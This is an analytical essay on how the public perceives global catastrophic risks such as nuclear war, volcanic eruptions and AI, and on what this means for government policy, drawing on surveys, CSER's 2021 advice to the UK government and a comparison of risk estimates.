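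A person who thinks war is more likely does not necessarily understand it better. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A war in the news can therefore raise the perceived danger without teaching anyone how a nuclear exchange might affect food supplies. The share of British adults who called themselves informed about national emergency plans barely changed, from 22% in 2025 to 23% in 2026, though knowing about government plans is only a small part of understanding global risk.

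### Fatalism and who controls the end

A fatalist about catastrophe believes that nothing people do will change whether it happens. The psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues measured something close to this in a study of beliefs about the end of the world. According to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, about a third of their 1,409 religiously diverse American participants agreed that the world would end within their lifetime. The researchers measured five beliefs: how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or other supernatural forces will cause it, how much influence one personally has over it, and whether it will be good or bad.

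The researchers then asked about economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks. People who believed that divine forces control the end of the world were less likely to support preventive measures, while those who felt some personal control were more willing to accept drastic government action.

This is what one would expect if fatalism reduces support for prevention, but neither belief is quite the same as fatalism. Someone can believe that God will decide how the world ends and still think that vaccines prevent deaths in the meantime, or feel personally powerless but think that governments could prevent a nuclear war. The study also measured beliefs and attitudes at the same time, so it cannot establish which caused which. The American and Canadian surveys together covered more than 3,400 people and found that Canadians think about the end of the world in similar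 ways to Americans. But the researchers did not test whether those beliefs affect responses to global risks in Canada, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*.

People who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it did not give up; they saw greater risk and supported more extreme action. This fits Mani's view that people do less about dangers that seem distant, but it fits less well with Billet's own remark, in the same announcement, that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. Dread may affect people differently from a belief that the end is near, but the reported results do not show that.

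Outright fatalism about more ordinary emergencies seems rare in Britain. In 2026, 74% of adults agreed that people can take effective action to prepare, and only 6% disagreed. A smaller majority, 61%, thought they were capable of doing so. A further 19% of all respondents said they avoided thinking about emergencies because it was stressful or worrying. This differs from fatalism, since a person may avoid thinking about a danger precisely because something could be done about it. The Cabinet Office defined an emergency as any large-scale incident with significant effects and directed respondents towards events in their area, so the same people might be much more fatalistic about human extinction.

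### Trust and the role of government

In New Zealand, people who trust scientists are more likely to want their government to plan for global catastrophe. Kerr, Boyd and Wilson (2025) reported a 2024 survey of 1,012 adults in *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks*, weighting the results to match the population by age, gender, education and ethnicity. Of those surveyed, 66% supported specific plans for catastrophes such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and 60% supported a dedicated commission or agency to monitor the risks. Between 8% and 15% were opposed, and about a quarter were neutral or unsure.

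Trust in scientists was the strongest predictor of support. Older, better educated and wealthier people were also more supportive, while political orientation made no major difference. Kerr and colleagues suggest that fatalism, low awareness, distrust and competing priorities may help explain why some people were neutral or opposed, but they did not measure how much each contributed.

They also suggest that iwi (Māori tribal) leaders, community representatives and politicians may be better messengers for people who distrust scientists. On St Vincent, too, people near the volcano relied heavily on one another for information. But a correlation between trust and support does not show that a more trusted messenger would change anyone's mind, and the New Zealand survey did not test whether one would.

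Trust may also encourage some kinds of action and discourage others. Someone who trusts experts may therefore support a national plan but see less need to prepare at home. Paton and colleagues suspected a similar effect among Auckland residents.

In 2026, 82% of British adults wanted the UK government to bear all or much of the responsibility for emergency preparation, down from 86% the year before, while 31% thought they should bear all or much of it themselves. Only 14% thought the country was largely or totally prepared, and the share who thought it was not prepared at all rose from 20% to 24%.

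These results fit Mani's emphasis on policymakers. If most people already want governments to prepare, public reluctance is probably not what stops governments from doing so. But none of the surveys measured what policymakers know, so they cannot show that policymakers lack awareness. A minister may understand a risk well and still expect no political reward for dealing with it.

That expectation could be realistic, because people can support a policy without caring much about it. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of the message test's co-authors work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The New Zealand figures may also be high partly because respondents didn't have to give anything up to support a plan. Kerr and colleagues argue for a national strategy, but they want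 citizens to deliberate about how such planning compares with other demands on government. The Oregon Research Institute is due to study that choice in the United States, using nationally representative surveys and experiments, in a project that runs until April 2028.

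## What follows for how governments handle global risks?

Most British adults want the government to take the main responsibility for emergencies, but ministers still have to choose which risks to deal with first. In September 2021, Mani and seven colleagues at CSER advised the UK government to involve the public in that choice. Their submission, *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021), answered a call for evidence on a planned National Resilience Strategy. Matthijs Maas led the work and the others contributed equally, so no single passage can safely be attributed to Mani alone.

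### The advice of 2021

Maas and colleagues wrote about "publics" in the plural, arguing that a danger affects communities differently and that some people may give high priority to a risk the government ranks low. They recommended participatory methods such as citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen to reflect the population hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. If the government's priorities still differed from the public's, they argued, it should say so openly, or people might lose trust in decision-makers.

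They also wanted the government to find out how people think about risk before deciding how to talk to them, the order Mani had proposed in 2020. CSER was due to start research within months on how people prioritise extreme risks and what they expect anyone to do about them. No such study appears in Mani's published work.

Since no single method suits every audience, they advised the government to use several and to test its messages. They listed scenario exercises, wargames and role-play among the "well-established and evidence-based" methods. That description was generous, since only a year earlier Mani was setting out to learn whether CSER's own role-playing game about AI affected anyone's decisions.

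Some of the most practical advice concerns partnerships and local communities. Electricity operators may have to cut power briefly to stop a failure from spreading, so the government should prepare to explain such cuts to the public. People in poverty face greater danger from many extreme risks, but they may avoid dealing with government because they do not expect their situation to improve. Local groups need resources to prepare as well as respond. But Maas and colleagues warned that local effort should not replace national and international work to prevent catastrophes.

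### What the government adopted

The planned strategy became the UK Government Resilience Framework. In his *2022 Statement on the Publication of Resilience Framework*, the minister Oliver Dowden told Parliament that it took a systemic approach to all national threats. The measures the government announced that December included an annual survey of public perceptions of risk, an annual statement to Parliament on risk and resilience, a measure of social vulnerability, and larger groups of outside experts to challenge its planning.

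Several of these resemble what CSER had asked for, but CSER's submission may not have caused them. The government had invited evidence from anyone, and a survey is a fairly obvious idea.

The survey also has a narrower purpose than Maas and colleagues had in mind. The Cabinet Office conducts it to inform future public communications on preparing for emergencies, whereas CSER wanted public views to also influence which risks the government tries to reduce.

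The UK Government called its 2023 National Risk Register the most transparent it had ever published. The register lists the dangers the government is planning for. Ministers could go further by explaining why the government ranks a danger lower than the public does, though this would be harder for them than publishing the list.

### From perception to policy

Spelled out, the reasoning behind CSER's advice is roughly this:

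1. The public's priorities may differ from the government's.
2. Those priorities should count, because the public will live with the results.
3. Citizens' assemblies can establish what people want once they have heard the evidence.
4. If the government then decides otherwise, explaining why will protect trust.

The difference in priorities between the public and the government is plausible, but Maas and colleagues offered no survey to show it. In 2024, only 9% of British adults named AI, unprompted, as a likely cause of extinction, whereas Toby Ord, whose work the submission cites repeatedly, considers AI the most likely cause of existential catastrophe this century. This comparison shows only that the public differs from one specialist. Comparing the public with the government would require a survey asking people to rank the dangers in the government's own risk assessment.

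An assembly has a clear advantage over a survey because it would give people time to think about AI as a threat to humanity. Many of those who do not mention AI have presumably never done so. But the organisers could greatly influence what people recommend through their choice of speakers. At the Harvard book talk, some people changed their estimates after one evening, and newcomers changed theirs most. The organisers would also have to recruit people who expect nothing from government, the group that Maas and colleagues worried about.

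The claim about trust is the least secure. The submission gives no evidence for it, and openness could reduce trust if people who learn that ministers have overruled an assembly conclude that the exercise was a sham. Concealing the disagreement would probably do more damage if people found out, though this is a guess.

### Whether people can judge unfamiliar risks

Even a well-run assembly might reach poor conclusions about dangers that nobody has experienced. Maas and colleagues themselves wrote that cognitive biases lead people to underestimate extreme risks. Sundaram and Mani describe one such bias, in which people may assume that humanity will go on surviving because it has survived so far. An assembly that reasoned this way could vote to spend nothing on reducing the risk of engineered pandemics.

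These biases affect officials and researchers too, and experts' rankings depend on more than facts. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that the most influential work on existential risk rests on moral views that few people are likely to share. They call this the "techno-utopian approach". In this approach, the future is valuable mainly because technology could allow enormous numbers of happy, enhanced beings to exist. In Nick Bostrom's version, it would be an existential catastrophe if people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress, as it would be if they went extinct in a nuclear war.

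Luke Kemp worked at CSER, so this criticism came partly from inside it. Maas and colleagues had asked the government to add Bostrom's definition of existential risk to the strategy's glossary. They also found it "heartening" that the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, had quoted Ord at the United Nations. Cremer and Kemp mention Johnson's reference to Ord as a sign of how much influence a small and unrepresentative field had gained.

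Values affect which remedies people choose as well as how they rank the risks. Cremer and Kemp point out that Ord recommends research into making advanced AI safe, when governments could instead delay or stop its development. Someone who strongly wants what AI might bring will accept more danger than someone who does not, and technical knowledge cannot settle which of them is right.

This is a good reply to the claim that experts should simply decide, but it does not show that the public estimates probabilities well. Cremer and Kemp want to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of which futures are worth protecting, though they accept that risk analysis will always be partly subjective. Their distinction suggests having specialists estimate how likely an event is and what harm it would do, and having an assembly say how much that harm matters and what people would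 give up to avoid it. Cremer and Kemp also have limited evidence about what the public values, since they cite only a few surveys and call for many more.

A British assembly would still leave out most of the people whom global catastrophes threaten, including foreigners and future generations. CSER researchers had separately supported a commissioner for future generations, which might help represent the second group.

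### One in 6 and one in 10,000

Volcanic risk is an example of how facts and values get mixed together in practice. The one-in-six figure from the 2022 *Nature* article is the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption in the next hundred years. Mani based it on ice cores, according to the University of Cambridge's announcement. Ord's 1 in 10,000 is the chance that a supervolcano causes an existential catastrophe.

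Mani's figure is based on how often such eruptions have happened. *Risk of volcano catastrophe 'a roll of the dice,' say experts* (2022) reports that the two researchers writing in *Nature* used a rate of one every 625 years. Dividing 100 years by 625 gives 16%, or about 1 in 6. Allowing for more than one eruption in a century lowers the chance of at least one to about 15%.

*Summary of The Precipice*, an online account of Ord's book, explains that ash and sulphate from a supervolcano could block sunlight and starve billions of people. Humanity could probably rebuild even then, so most of the existential risk comes from the possibility that civilisation collapses and never recovers. The two kinds of figure are related as follows:

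chance of existential catastrophe = chance of eruption × chance that an eruption leads to one

If both estimates were correct, and every such catastrophe began with an eruption of magnitude 7 or above, about 1 in 1,700 of these eruptions would end in existential catastrophe. This is not obviously too low, since civilisation survived Tambora, a magnitude 7 eruption, in 1815. Ord also had larger eruptions in mind, and Cassidy notes that the last one that large was in New Zealand 26,000 years ago.

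Sundaram and Mani were therefore wrong to treat the 1-in-6 figure as evidence that Ord had wildly underestimated the risk. Their description of the eruption as "civilization-threatening" also needs an argument, because Tambora shows that magnitude alone does not make it so. Cassidy argues that the world now depends on a globalised food trade, which an eruption could disrupt by ruining harvests in several major growing regions or blocking trade routes. He considers analyses like Ord's too simplistic because they miss such effects. He may be right, but he and Mani would have to estimate how likely those effects are before they could improve on Ord's number.

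### Whether low estimates lead to neglect

Sundaram and Mani's practical complaint was that low figures make funders neglect volcanoes. The UK government's 2021 proposals lend this some support. They said that it might "not be practicable" to plan for existential risks that are statistically unlikely. Maas and colleagues accepted this for exploding stars but not in general, because a small yearly risk adds up. They cited models that put the chance of nuclear war as high as 1.17% a year. Over 77 years, that becomes:

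1 − (1 − 0.0117)⁷⁷ ≈ 0.60

A child born today would have about a 60% chance of experiencing a nuclear war if the highest estimate were correct and the risk stayed the same.

Asteroid defence is strong evidence that a low probability is not enough to make governments neglect a risk. Maas and colleagues put the chance of a large strike over the next century at perhaps 1 in a million, yet NASA and the European Space Agency both have planetary defence programmes. In 2022, Mani said that deflecting asteroids had once seemed as inconceivable as interfering with volcanoes does now.

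Ord's estimates can help the case for funding work on volcanoes. Cassidy and Mani note in *The Risk of Huge Volcanic Eruptions* that Ord and others rank volcanoes as the largest natural existential risk, 100 times greater than asteroids and comets combined. That would give a funder choosing among natural hazards reason to start with volcanoes, but a funder choosing among all hazards might not, since Ord's estimate for AI is a thousand times higher than his estimate for volcanoes. His numbers may therefore draw money away from volcanoes in some decisions and towards them in others, and nobody has measured which happens more.

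Cassidy and Mani found no coordinated action or large-scale investment to reduce the global effects of big eruptions. They later helped found the Global Volcano Risk Alliance, which campaigns to change this, so they now have an institutional stake in that finding as well as expertise.

The number a government should use depends partly on what it is trying to protect. If it cares mainly about people alive today, the chance of an eruption that could cause widespread hunger matters a great deal, whether or not humanity would recover. Ord's figure is more relevant to a government that cares most about the very long-term future. A citizens' assembly could reasonably debate that choice if someone first explained that the figures describe different events.

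### Governing one hazard at a time

Governments and international bodies mostly deal with these dangers separately, as Sundaram and Mani found in their 2025 review. The arrangements vary a good deal:

| Hazard | Main arrangements | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | A convention in force since 1975 bans them | No system for verifying compliance, and a small budget |
| Pandemics | The World Health Organization can declare an international emergency | Its recommendations do not bind countries, and nobody enforces the rules on preparedness |
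| Nuclear war | Treaties restrict the spread of weapons and commit five nuclear states to disarm | The same five states hold vetoes on the Security Council, which has not enforced that commitment |
| Asteroids | A warning network monitors threats, and space agencies plan responses together | Planning for disaster response is less developed |
| AI | Researchers have proposed many kinds of international institution | Governance has not kept up with the technology |

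People working on planetary defence have had some practice at responding to a possible impact. Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in late 2024 and later put its chance of hitting Earth at more than 1%. This triggered the warning network, which shared information with governments and organised further observations. By April 2025, those observations had ruled out an impact.

Sundaram and Mani cite a review by Maas and Villalobos that sorted proposals for governing AI into seven models, from bodies that build scientific consensus to ones that enforce restrictions or respond to emergencies. Sundaram and Mani warn that governments could adopt some of these and still overlook how AI could make other dangers worse.

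That weakness extends beyond AI. A hazard often becomes a global catastrophe because something else fails, such as food supplies or shipping, and Sundaram and Mani report that governance of these vulnerabilities is even patchier than governance of the hazards. Responsibility is also hard to assign. In practice, the job mostly falls to national governments, few of which have much reason to pay for protection that would mainly benefit other countries or later generations. A 2022 US law requires the country's disaster planners to assess global catastrophic risks as a group, though Sundaram and Mani could not tell how legislators had chosen the hazards it lists.

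Asking the public to rank hazards could repeat the problem, because a fragile food system would not appear on the list. A large eruption, a nuclear war and an asteroid impact could all darken the sky and ruin harvests. An assembly might do better to consider how much the country should spend on feeding people through several years of poor harvests. It could settle that without deciding whether Ord's figure for volcanoes is too low. Some of the preparations would also help in smaller food crises, which happen far more often.
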